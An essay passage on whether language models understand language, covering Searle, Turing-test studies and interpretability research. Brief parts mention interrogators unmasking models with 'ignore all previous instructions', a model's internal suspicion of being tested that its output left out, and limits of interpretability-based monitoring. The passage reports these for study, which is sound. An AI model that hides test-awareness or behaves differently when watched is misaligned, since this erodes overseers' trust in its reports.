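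The philosopher Grindrod goes a little further, using Millikan's theory that a word is about something when it does its job by means of a mapping onto the world. He argues that language models produce words using a mapping between their internal states and external facts, so their words have intentionality. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that, even if this is true, it doesn't show that models make the connection intentionally, so it can't justify crediting them with minds. The reply is sound, but Grindrod's claim would still matter if it were true. Searle thought that a computer's symbols were about something only in the minds of its programmers and users, and Grindrod offers a way for them to be about something without those people.

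Both sides have accused each other of dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the body. Searle thought strong AI was dualist because it treated the mind as a program that could run on anything, as though brains didn't matter. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) makes the same charge against critics of language models, because they end up appealing to some private experience beyond everything a learner could pick up from language. Neither accusation is quite fair, since a supporter of strong AI can insist that a program always needs some physical machine, and a critic can ask only for contact with the physical things that words refer to, such as coconuts.

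*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says researchers are still "deeply divided" over whether models understand, and part of the disagreement is over what the word means. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the human kind that comes with a body and experience. It says current models have rich internal representations but lack the human kind of understanding. People could accept both judgements and still disagree about whether Searle's man understands, when he gives the right answers in Chinese without knowing that they are about a hamburger.

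## Does a stricter test escape the objections?

Searle assumed from the start that the man in his room would pass any test, so no improvement to the test could answer his objection. Most complaints about PARRY instead concern how Colby's group ran its experiments. Someone who accepts all of these complaints can still think that a properly run test would be good evidence of understanding.

To meet all these complaints, a test needs several things. The judges must know that one of the two parties is a machine and, as Dennett insisted, be free to ask anything. The human rival should be trying to prove that he is human, which a patient answering a doctor's questions isn't doing. The judges need enough time to follow up a suspicious answer. The experimenters also need a control, a program that everyone agrees understands nothing. If judges can't pick out the control, as happened with RANDOM-PARRY,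 their failure to pick out a better program means very little. In the 1972 machine-or-patient test, the judges knew about the program, but none of the other conditions was met. Even the interactive test of 1979 lacked a control and a rival who was trying to prove he was human.

### Contests with built-in excuses

The first public contest moved further away from such a test. On 8 November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston hosted the first competition for a prize established by Hugh Loebner. Shieber (1994), who was a referee, described the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The organisers thought no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public with no special expertise in computer science. Each judge talked to six programs and two people,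 for about seven minutes each.

Out of 60 verdicts on programs, eight were "human". Five of those went to the winner, a program by Joseph Weintraub whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Whimsy of this sort is mostly non sequiturs, so replies that made no sense still fit the topic. Shieber named the strategy "PARRY's finesse". Colby also entered a program, which discussed relationship problems, and two judges took it for a person. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human contestant discussing Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

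The ban on trickery probably helped the programs as much as the narrow topics did. Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, or repeating a question several times, but the rules did not allow either.

The contest ran until 2019 without any program winning the larger prizes for passing a fuller test. But in 2014, the organisers of an event marking 60 years since Turing's death announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object that the organisers treated Turing's prediction about the year 2000 as a pass mark, and that the persona may have made the judges more tolerant. A boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for odd grammar and for not knowing things, much as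 PARRY's clerk had an excuse for changing the subject.

### Two chats side by side

Jones and Bergen met most of the conditions at once in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), an earlier version of which they circulated in 2025. An interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a program at the same time, knowing that one of them was a machine. Both tried to seem human. After five minutes at most, the interrogator said which one he thought was the person, how confident he was, and why.

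The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human contestant. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the programs delayed their replies to imitate typing. This produced 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages exchanged over 4.2 minutes.

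Three of the programs were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. ELIZA was the control. In a basic prompt, the researchers told each model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it useful information such as recent news. For GPT-4.5 and LLaMA, they also tried a longer prompt that gave the model the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this prompt after trying five on seven models.

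To find out whether five minutes was too short, they later ran 396 games of exactly 15 minutes each, with 205 new Prolific participants. The median rose to 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human, so guessing would produce 50.

| Program | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
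|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMA, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

PARRY's judges might have been guessing, but guessing does not explain GPT-4.5's results. If the interrogators had guessed, they would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about half the time, but they picked it over a real person nearly three times in four. They could also recognise a less convincing program, since they identified ELIZA in 77 per cent of the five-minute games and 83 per cent of the longer ones.

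The evidence for LLaMA is weaker. Among the students it won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with guessing but also with students recognising it more than 60 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the rate was not significantly below half. They acknowledge that this criterion relies on failing to find a difference, which is not a problem for GPT-4.5's results.

### What the judges asked

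These interrogators had the freedom Dennett wanted but made little use of it. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk, asking about the other party's day or job. In half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, such as Turing's sum and chess problem. Dennett blamed professional habit for the tame questions PARRY's psychiatrists asked, but students and online volunteers asked tame questions too.

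When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27 per cent) or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random keys, or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions. The Loebner rules banned similar tricks. Jones and Bergen caution that the tricks may not explain the accuracy, since the people who tried them may just have been better interrogators.

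Ignorance was also a good clue that a witness was human. One interrogator chose a witness who did not know "something that any AI should know". Turing had written that a machine built for the game would get sums wrong on purpose, and a language model now has to pretend not to know about many other subjects too. Similarly, some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

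### When other researchers tried

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with a game that followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could. They put the interrogator and the contestants in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and set no time limit. The interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, in 36 of 37 games. The team also ran 37 rounds of Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and the interrogators were right in only 16.

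They concluded that claims of a pass were premature, and suspected that short time limits explained the earlier successes. Their own data do not support this well. Their games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, slightly less than the long San Diego games in which GPT-5 and LLaMA passed, and the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator got it right. The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. Their prompt asked for replies in "formal language", which makes people suspect a machine. In San Diego, GPT-4o lost about four games in five when it played without a persona.

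The man-woman game is also useful because it measures how often an ordinary man deceives the interrogator. That was Turing's standard, and hardly anyone had measured it. In New Zealand the men succeeded in 21 of 37 games, or 57 per cent. GPT-5's 59 per cent would have met that standard, although the comparison is loose because the players and conditions were different.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to fail in Finnish, which has far less written text to learn from than English and whose formal and everyday forms differ widely. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt for the game, to reduce their own influence on its success. Of the 36 Finnish judges, 17 finally identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

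There was no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. But each judge was also answering someone else's questions and asked only about five on average, so a long session didn't guarantee thorough questioning. The test has the same statistical weakness as Colby's with 41 psychiatrists. Excluding undecided judges, 52 per cent of answers were correct, with a 95 per cent interval from about 34 to 69. There was no control program either, so the result supports the San Diego one but adds little to it.

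The Finnish judges' reasons are more informative. In 23 exchanges, a judge cited colloquial language as a sign that the writer was human. Two of these judgements were correct and 15 were wrong, because the colloquial writer was usually the model. It had been instructed not to write tidy Finnish, and judges chose it as the human over people who did.

### Was reading transcripts the problem?

Critics of PARRY's 1972 test have objected most to its judges reading conversations they could not influence. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) measured how much this matters. Students held 616 conversations of up to five minutes, each with either a person or a program, and judged which it was. Another 50 students then judged a sample of these conversations from transcripts. The questioners were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent. The difference was not significant,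 though the study could have missed a true gap of several points. An earlier study by the same group had found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and questioners came from different populations.

The readers also identified ELIZA 88 per cent of the time, so a transcript can contain plenty of evidence that one party is a machine, even for someone who can't add a question. PARRY's readers had poor transcripts to work from. The students whose conversations Rathi and colleagues used knew that they might be talking to a program and asked questions accordingly. PARRY's interviewers did not know about the program, and the human it was compared with was a disturbed patient. These two faults probably helped PARRY, and RANDOM-PARRY, more than the transcript format did.

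Longer or livelier conversations do not automatically help readers recognise a machine. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that people trying to tell real group discussions from generated ones had a success rate of 61 per cent, with no significant effect of length.

These tests have not yet used expert judges, so the passes so far show what ordinary people fail to notice. Temtsin and colleagues excluded students of computer science and philosophy, following Turing's remark that an interrogator should not be an expert on machines. In San Diego, people who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than the rest. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting real experts in AI or psychology, and rewarding judges or letting them practise with feedback.

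### Questions that only experience could answer

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French accepted that anything able to pass the test would be intelligent. But he argued that if the judge asked "subcognitive" questions, which probe the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime, only something that had lived in the world as people do could pass.

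In one kind of question, the judge asks for a rating from 0 to 10. The judge might ask how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name a child gives a teddy bear. Neither word is in any dictionary. French thought "Flugblogs" would sound awful because it calls up words like "ugh", "blob" and "bog", whereas "Flugly" calls up "snugly", "cuddly" and an endearing sort of ugliness. The judge can also use ordinary words, and ask for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places or purses as weapons.

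The day before the test, the judge puts 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people. The judge then asks both contestants the same questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average as the human. French also proposed timing the contestants. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and a machine would have no way to predict how large this effect should be for every pair of words.

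Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a program with no body could answer subcognitive questions using statistics about text. His program searched 350 million web pages for words that tended to occur together. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the program failed even on simple questions because it ignored context and how the words were related. The criticism was fair, but we can learn little from it about current language models, which do take account of context.

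French's scoring rule also has a weakness that matters more now than it did in 1990. Real people differ from the average on many questions, so a machine that has learnt the average well could win by being more typical than any individual. Suppose people on average give dry leaves a 4 as hiding places. If a woman who often played in leaf piles as a child says 8 and a model that has absorbed the common opinion says 4, the rule would pick the model as the human. A judge would need to know how far people usually stray from the average, as well as the average itself.

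None of the recent tests used French's ratings or timings, so his prediction is still untested in its original form. The nearest evidence is mixed. In San Diego, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Among rock climbers, though, Segersven and Henttonen report that a language model used the slang and got the facts right but could not describe fear or the discipline of training convincingly. The climbers knew that fear first-hand and could apparently tell what was wrong. This fits French's view, but a model trained on more climbers' diaries might have done better.

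French did not recommend his questions as a way to improve the Turing test. He compared the test to a test for flight devised by islanders who have only seen seagulls fly. They track a machine and a seagull by radar, and certify that the machine flies if they can never tell the two apart. Helicopters, bats and albatrosses all fail. In the same way, a Turing test that included his questions would fail anything that understood language slightly differently from us.

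### Simulated patients, fifty years on

Medical schools now use language models to play patients so that students can practise interviewing, so it should be easy to repeat Colby's experiment with a far better program. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*. They took 44 transcripts of practice consultations, mostly about respiratory illness, in which a qualified doctor had played the patient. They summarised the patient's symptoms and history from each transcript, gave the summary to GPT-4o, and asked it the original questions.

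Fifty psychology students then judged 20 short dialogues, ten with the model and ten with a human "patient". Half the students got no hint, and they took 68 per cent of the model's dialogues and 78 per cent of the real ones for human. The other half got a brief hint that computers tend to be formal, avoid "um" and "ah", seldom repeat words and may go on longer. Overall accuracy was 55 per cent without the hint and 68 per cent with it.

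The hint contains nothing about medicine or about following a question. The model made few errors of either kind, since two clinical educators judged 96.6 per cent of its replies accurate and appropriate, and 2.8 per cent contained invented facts. Somebody with a cough is also expected to make sense, so incoherent replies could not be excused as symptoms. However, the judges were students, and the humans and the model both simulated patients, so the study can't show whether clinicians could tell the model from a real patient.

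In most studies of simulated psychiatric patients, clinicians judge whether the simulation seems real. *DIPSY* (2026) had three licensed clinical psychologists in South Korea assess whether its simulated patients talked like real ones. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed patients played by GPT-5.6 in 30 cases, with the model instructed in two ways. With detailed profiles, the experts' first diagnosis matched the intended disorder in 29 cases, and they flagged errors in four interviews. With plain case descriptions, their first diagnosis matched in 24 cases, and they flagged errors in 16 interviews.

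These numbers are impressive, but they are the same type of evidence as Colby's informal report that nearly every clinician who interviewed PARRY called it paranoid. Weizenbaum mocked this kind of evidence with his silent typewriter. According to the paper, its study does not establish equivalence to real patients, because no real patients took part.

*The Average Patient* (2026) did compare simulated patients with real people, though with questionnaires instead of interviews. It matched simulated patients with real respondents who had the same total score, for instance on a standard nine-question depression form, and then compared their answers question by question. The simulated answers differed from the real ones in a way that did not show in the total scores. A clinician who reads one convincing interview is even less likely to notice such a pattern, because it appears only across many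 patients.

None of these studies tests whether clinicians can tell a language model from a real psychiatric patient. Colby's group ran that kind of test with PARRY in 1972. Repeating it today would require real patients' consent. It would also still compare the machine with an uncooperative person, so it would be a better test of the simulation than of understanding.

### Understanding or a human style?

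A stricter test answers the objections that depended on PARRY's circumstances. In the San Diego test, the judges knew what they were looking for and could ask what they liked, the human rivals wanted to win, and the judges identified the control program as a machine. Several language models passed anyway. PARRY's results therefore discredit only the lax tests it passed, not conversation tests in general. The stricter test may still not measure understanding.

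The persona results are the best reason for doubt. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with the basic prompt and 73 per cent with the persona prompt, which added a few lines telling it how to behave, including instructions about slang and shyness. These presumably did little to change whatever understanding the model had, so most of the improvement must have come from style. Similarly, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA without a persona, even though it can summarise a contract or explain a joke and ELIZA can't.

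The persona also has something of PARRY's finesse, because a shy young person can give short answers and admit to knowing little. Temtsin and colleagues noticed that an earlier prompt by the San Diego group, which told the model that it was bad at maths and not very knowledgeable, resembled Goostman. Jones and Bergen answer that a program can lose for superficial reasons but can't win by tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the real people it meets. This is a good answer to the charge that the judges were excusing nonsense, since they could compare the program with a sensible person on the other half of the screen. It is a weaker defence of the test as a measure of intelligence, because seeming more human than a real person may be largely a matter of style.

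Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated comprehension from style more cleanly. They used short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, each followed by a question about what a character was thinking. They kept only answers that earned full marks, and showed each of 3,824 people one answer by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Because both answers were correct, nobody could identify the machine by looking for a misunderstanding of the story.

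Human judges could still tell the answers apart to some extent. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 1.36 when looking for GPT-4's answer and 0.77 when looking for GPT-5's. When looking for the human answer instead, they scored 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could separate GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored about 2. The human judges kept treating long answers as a sign of a machine, which had worked for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.

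So the machine's answers still differed from people's, but the difference had nothing to do with getting the story right. Before the researchers removed the imperfect answers, GPT-4 had earned full marks 119 times out of 120, and people 295 times out of 400. If anything, choosing the party that understood the stories better would have misled the judges, usually into choosing the machine.

Bergen similarly concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models were winning because they made mistakes like a person's, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

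The judges' reasons don't show that comprehension played no part. People explain a choice by what differed between the options, so if both contestants follow the conversation, only style is left to mention. Someone choosing between two competent plumbers may likewise talk about punctuality. If a contestant had answered a question about exams by describing somebody's lunch, the judge would have mentioned that first. Following the conversation may still be necessary for a pass, and the best models may now do it well enough that judges no longer notice it.

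A better control than ELIZA could check this. ELIZA differs from GPT-4.5 in both comprehension and style, so either could explain its failure. A modern RANDOM-PARRY could send judges the persona's own messages, slang and typos included, but taken from other conversations. If judges quickly identified it as a machine, that would show that passing at least requires replies that fit what the judge typed. They probably would in a 15-minute conversation, but none of these experiments tried this control.

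Passing with that control in place would be good evidence of understanding in the sense of responding appropriately, at least on the subjects judges raise, which are still mostly small talk. It would also be some evidence against Bender and Koller's expectation that a sensitive enough test would expose a system trained only on text, though the models that passed had other training as well. Fifteen minutes of free conversation also rules out Block's lookup table, but it does not answer his more general point about inner processes or Searle's argument.

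## Can looking inside a program settle the question?

If Block is right that inner processes matter, someone who learns how a program works may have to revise what they concluded from its conversation. PARRY is a good test case because anyone can read all its rules. They show that the interviewer was wrong to interpret the line about gangsters as a defensive answer, though it was a natural interpretation.

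Reading the rules can also support a generous interpretation. When the 1974 program rejected a compliment after an insult, the rules show that its reply depended on the insult. A sceptic who hadn't read them might have suspected a stock line that happened to fit.

### Why PARRY's rules persuade people

Few people who have read PARRY's rules would say that it understood its interviewers, but some of the reasons they might give are weak. PARRY followed rules, matched patterns and knew very little, but none of these facts rules out understanding. People's nerve cells also behave in regular ways that scientists can write down. A driver who brakes at a red octagon is matching a pattern, and also knows what a stop sign is for. A two-year-old who has never heard of a bookie can still understand "milk" well enough to ask for more and to complain if the cup contains water.

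A better reason is that "Mafia" was connected to so little in PARRY. The word raised PARRY's fear and led to a few stored beliefs and some prepared lines. If someone had replaced "Mafia" with "Rotary Club" in every pattern, belief and reply, PARRY would have run exactly as before, with the same fear and the same accusations, because it contained nothing else that could conflict with the change. The same swap in a person's beliefs would conflict with whatever else he knew about the Rotary Club, such as its lunches and charity raffles.

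In PARRY, the word "Mafia" was therefore not connected to other concepts or to actual gangsters. More programming could have connected it to other concepts, with rules about crime, courts and Sicily. Searle and his critics dispute whether any amount of programming could connect it to gangsters. Because PARRY lacked both kinds of connection, people can agree that it did not understand even if they disagree about which missing connection was decisive.

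### Does explaining a program refute it?

Weizenbaum began his 1966 paper on ELIZA with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. He wrote that once someone explains a program clearly enough, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer thinks "I could have written that". The observer then moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum hoped his readers would do this with ELIZA.

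Weizenbaum's maxim is a fair description of how people react, and Turing had noticed something similar with his paper chess machine. But it fails as an argument against understanding, because it would apply to people too. If a complete science of the brain explained every step by which people follow a sentence, nobody would conclude that they had never understood one. Weizenbaum did not apply the maxim that way himself. A year later he claimed that his script for sums understood what users told it, although he knew exactly how it worked.

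Explaining how ELIZA works does count against it, specifically because the explanation shows how little of a sentence the program follows. Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to a foreigner with a good ear who hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been that way. The speaker would assume that he had understood the whole sentence.

Once ELIZA has found a keyword, it deletes everything after the next comma or full stop. If someone typed "You remind me of my brother, who died last week", the words "who died last week" could not affect the reply.

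An explanation of how a program works gives an observer reason to stop crediting it with understanding if it shows that the program did less than the observer had assumed. If it only shows how the program does what the observer thought it did, it removes the surprise but gives no reason to withdraw the credit. For example, explaining how a pupil carries the one doesn't show that the pupil can't add.

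Nobody can look at a language model and think "I could have written that", because nobody wrote its rules. Training sets billions of numbers, and an engineer could print them all without learning why the model gave a particular answer. Some of the magic remains because nobody has found the explanation yet, but that isn't evidence that the model understands. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability are trying to find that explanation.

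### A board game inside a model

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried this with a small language model and the board game Othello. Two players take turns putting black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the discs' current colours to tell whether a move is legal, and some discs may have changed several times.

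Li and colleagues gave the model only lists of moves such as "F4", never a board, and trained it to predict a legal next move. Each of the 60 playable squares counted as a word. After training on 20 million random games, the model's first choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To check whether it had memorised the games, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on games outside its training data.

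The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the model. They trained a probe, a second, much smaller program, to guess whether each square was empty, black or white using only the numbers inside the model at that moment. The best probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong.

Training had evidently put the board into a form that the probe could use, rather than leaving the probe to work it out from traces of the moves. An untrained model also carries those traces, but probes of the same kind got about 26 per cent of squares wrong when they read one. A version of the model trained on about 110,000 championship games, instead of 20 million, made more illegal moves, and its internal board was less accurate, with at least 9 per cent of squares wrong.

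Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is there. A footprint contains information about a shoe, but the sand makes no use of it. To find out whether the model used its board, Li and colleagues changed it. They picked one disc and adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe reported the opposite colour:

new numbers = old numbers − step size × slope of the probe's error

The error is the gap between the probe's reading and the altered board, and the slope gives the direction in which that gap grows fastest. Subtracting the slope from the numbers brings the probe's reading closer to the altered board. The researchers had to repeat the edit at each later stage of the calculation, because those stages partly restored the real board from earlier moves. The model's predictions then shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the model used its internal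 board to choose its moves.

Simpler probes, which only add up the model's numbers with fixed weights, had failed in this study, getting more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this was because the model labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, so the labels swapped every turn. Once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", a simple probe could work out the board position.

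They could also edit it more simply. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how they pushed the numbers for an empty square in the direction that meant "mine", which was enough to change the predicted moves. Researchers who look only for their own categories can easily miss a structure that is organised differently in the model, so failing to find one is weak evidence that it isn't there.

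Li and colleagues cite Bender and Koller among those who think that learning to predict sequences is inherently limiting. Li and colleagues' own model is a partial counterexample, since it learned only from strings of symbols and recovered the state of the game they described. But Othello is an easy case, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas text about coconuts leaves out much about them. The model also didn't learn that discs are solid objects, and nobody trained it to win. It tracked the board very well, but it would be odd to say that it understood Othello as a player does.

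### What researchers have found in language models

Researchers have since found similar structures in models that people talk to. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews this work. One example is a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that other researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The feature became active when the model received pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it, in several languages and under descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Only the bridge produced the feature's strongest activity. When the researchers forced that activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

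This result shows that the feature affected what the model wrote, but PARRY's fear variable would pass the same test. Setting it to 20 would make PARRY end the interview, but that wouldn't show that the program was afraid. The bridge feature is better evidence because many different things activate it and no programmer had listed them, whereas PARRY recognised the Mafia only from words that its builders had thought of. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to computer code that draws eyes.

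*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examined individual neurons, the small units that carry out a language model's calculations. To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. Someone could remove one of PARRY's beliefs by deleting a line, whereas a language model's facts are spread over related ideas. This spread is roughly what we would expect under conceptual role theory if the model understood those facts.

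A less favorable example from the same study is a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The two share only a name, so the neuron seems to deal with a word rather than a person or a piece of software.

Models may also plan what they write. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal state already contained signs of "rabbit", the word that would end that line. The researchers edited that state, replacing rabbits with mice and carrots with cheese. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common endings were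 then "mouse" and "house". A program that only counted which words usually follow one another would not need to represent the rhyme before starting the line.

### Shortcuts and incomplete explanations

Researchers have also found many cruder processes. Beckmann and Queloz cite studies in which language models recited training text word for word, relied on counts of which words occur together, or used rules of thumb based on superficial clues. They conclude that the same model contains both these shortcuts and the more sophisticated structures. A good answer may therefore come from either, and finding a sophisticated structure behind one answer does not guarantee that the model used a similar one for the next.

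For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model was responding to subtle, misleading cues that the writer's first language was not English. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They traced the behavior to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. A judge who received a Russian reply might have invented a clever reason for it, as PARRY's interviewers did for its changes of subject.

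If *Natural Language Autoencoders* is right, a model asked which process it used to produce an answer can leave out something that influenced that answer. The paper reports cases in which the internal state of Claude Opus 4.6 indicated a suspicion that it was taking a test, while its output did not mention one. The researchers could not observe the suspicion directly, so they checked that its signs appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic.

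Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that language models have a limited set of internal representations that the models can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning. Much more processing happens automatically outside this set. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report what is in the set when asked, but is less able to report the rest. Its explanations might then be accurate but still omit most of what produced the answer.

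People also misjudge why they said something, yet nobody concludes that they didn't understand the conversation. An incomplete self-explanation is therefore weak evidence against understanding. But it also weakens one kind of evidence for understanding, because a judge can't take a fluent account of the reasoning as proof that the reasoning took place.

### How much the methods can show

None of these methods gives researchers anything like PARRY's rulebook. The tool behind the rhyme experiment uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy turns the model's internal numbers into a few paragraphs of English, and the other rebuilds the numbers from the English alone. Researchers train the pair until the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the text has to carry information about them. After training, the rebuilt numbers account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation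 in the originals, so the text is still incomplete.

The text that the tool produces can also be false. For example, it may name a king who is never mentioned in a passage about a dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and they trust a claim more if the tool repeats it at several neighbouring points in the passage. But a language model that writes plausible English about another model's state can easily add meaning that the state doesn't contain, just as ELIZA's users read too much into its replies. The researchers therefore checked their conclusions by other means, such as searching the training data.

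*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original goal of fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult. The team now focuses on research that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn internal states into text already support Anthropic's monitoring systems, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main protection against bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change of direction by Google DeepMind's team.

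Lindsey also writes that models now do more of their reasoning outside the text they produce. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. This makes it more necessary to look inside a model, because its text becomes a poorer guide to how it reached its answer.

Much of this evidence comes from a company that studies its own models, and outsiders can't examine those models' internal numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and versions of their tool for openly available models, so other researchers can at least test the method.

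### What would change anyone's mind

Someone who holds a strict behavioural standard doesn't need any of these findings. If understanding is just responding well, a system that responds well to everything understands, whatever is inside it. Inspection could still save such a person time, since nobody can ask every question. A judge might chat with ELIZA for an hour without noticing that it ignores whatever follows a comma, but anyone who reads the rule knows at once. On this view, inspecting a program helps predict how it will respond in future conversations, but if the prediction is wrong, its actual responses determine whether it understands.

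Moor treats a pass as evidence that can be outweighed by later findings, including findings about how the machine works inside. In the earlier example, a sceptic who saw a machine answer ten unconnected questions raised their estimate of the chance that it understood from 1 per cent to 86 per cent. Suppose researchers then discover that the machine had memorised several of the answers, and that such a discovery is five times as likely with a machine that doesn't understand as with one that does. The estimate falls to about 55 per cent. The factor of five is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. Researchers would have to compare the insides of machines already known to understand with those of machines known not to.

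Findings like these matter most to Block, who thinks the kind of processing decides the question. The Othello board and the prepared rhyme count in favour of a model, and a memorised passage counts against it. Because one model can use both kinds of processing, the verdict might differ from one answer to the next. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which processes handle a particular task, rather than whether language models as a class understand.

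They also offer an account of the "richness" that Block could not define. They assume that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguish three levels:

- a concept connects different descriptions of the same thing
- a fact connects concepts
- a principle connects many facts

Their example of a principle comes from small models that for a long time seem only to memorise their training examples, then suddenly do well on new ones. Researchers call this grokking. The model usually becomes simpler inside at that point, as if a short method had replaced a long list. This fits Block's contrast between working something out and looking it up. But a critic who thinks understanding requires more than grasping connections can accept all these results and still reject the conclusion.

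Searle is such a critic. The man in his room could do the Othello model's arithmetic on paper, 512 numbers at a time for each move, and pass out legal moves without knowing they belonged to a game. A researcher with a probe could then find the board in his notes. Searle would say the board was there only for the researcher. His opponents can answer that the board determined the moves whether or not a researcher looked. Searle would reply that the valves in his water pipes also determine what comes out, and he would still deny that they understand anything.

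Evidence about the program therefore can't change Searle's mind. His later writings connect understanding with consciousness, but the evidence for a global workspace can't change his mind either, because Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models experience anything. Searle might accept evidence that a computer's hardware had the same power to produce understanding as a brain, but nobody knows what to look for without an account of that power.
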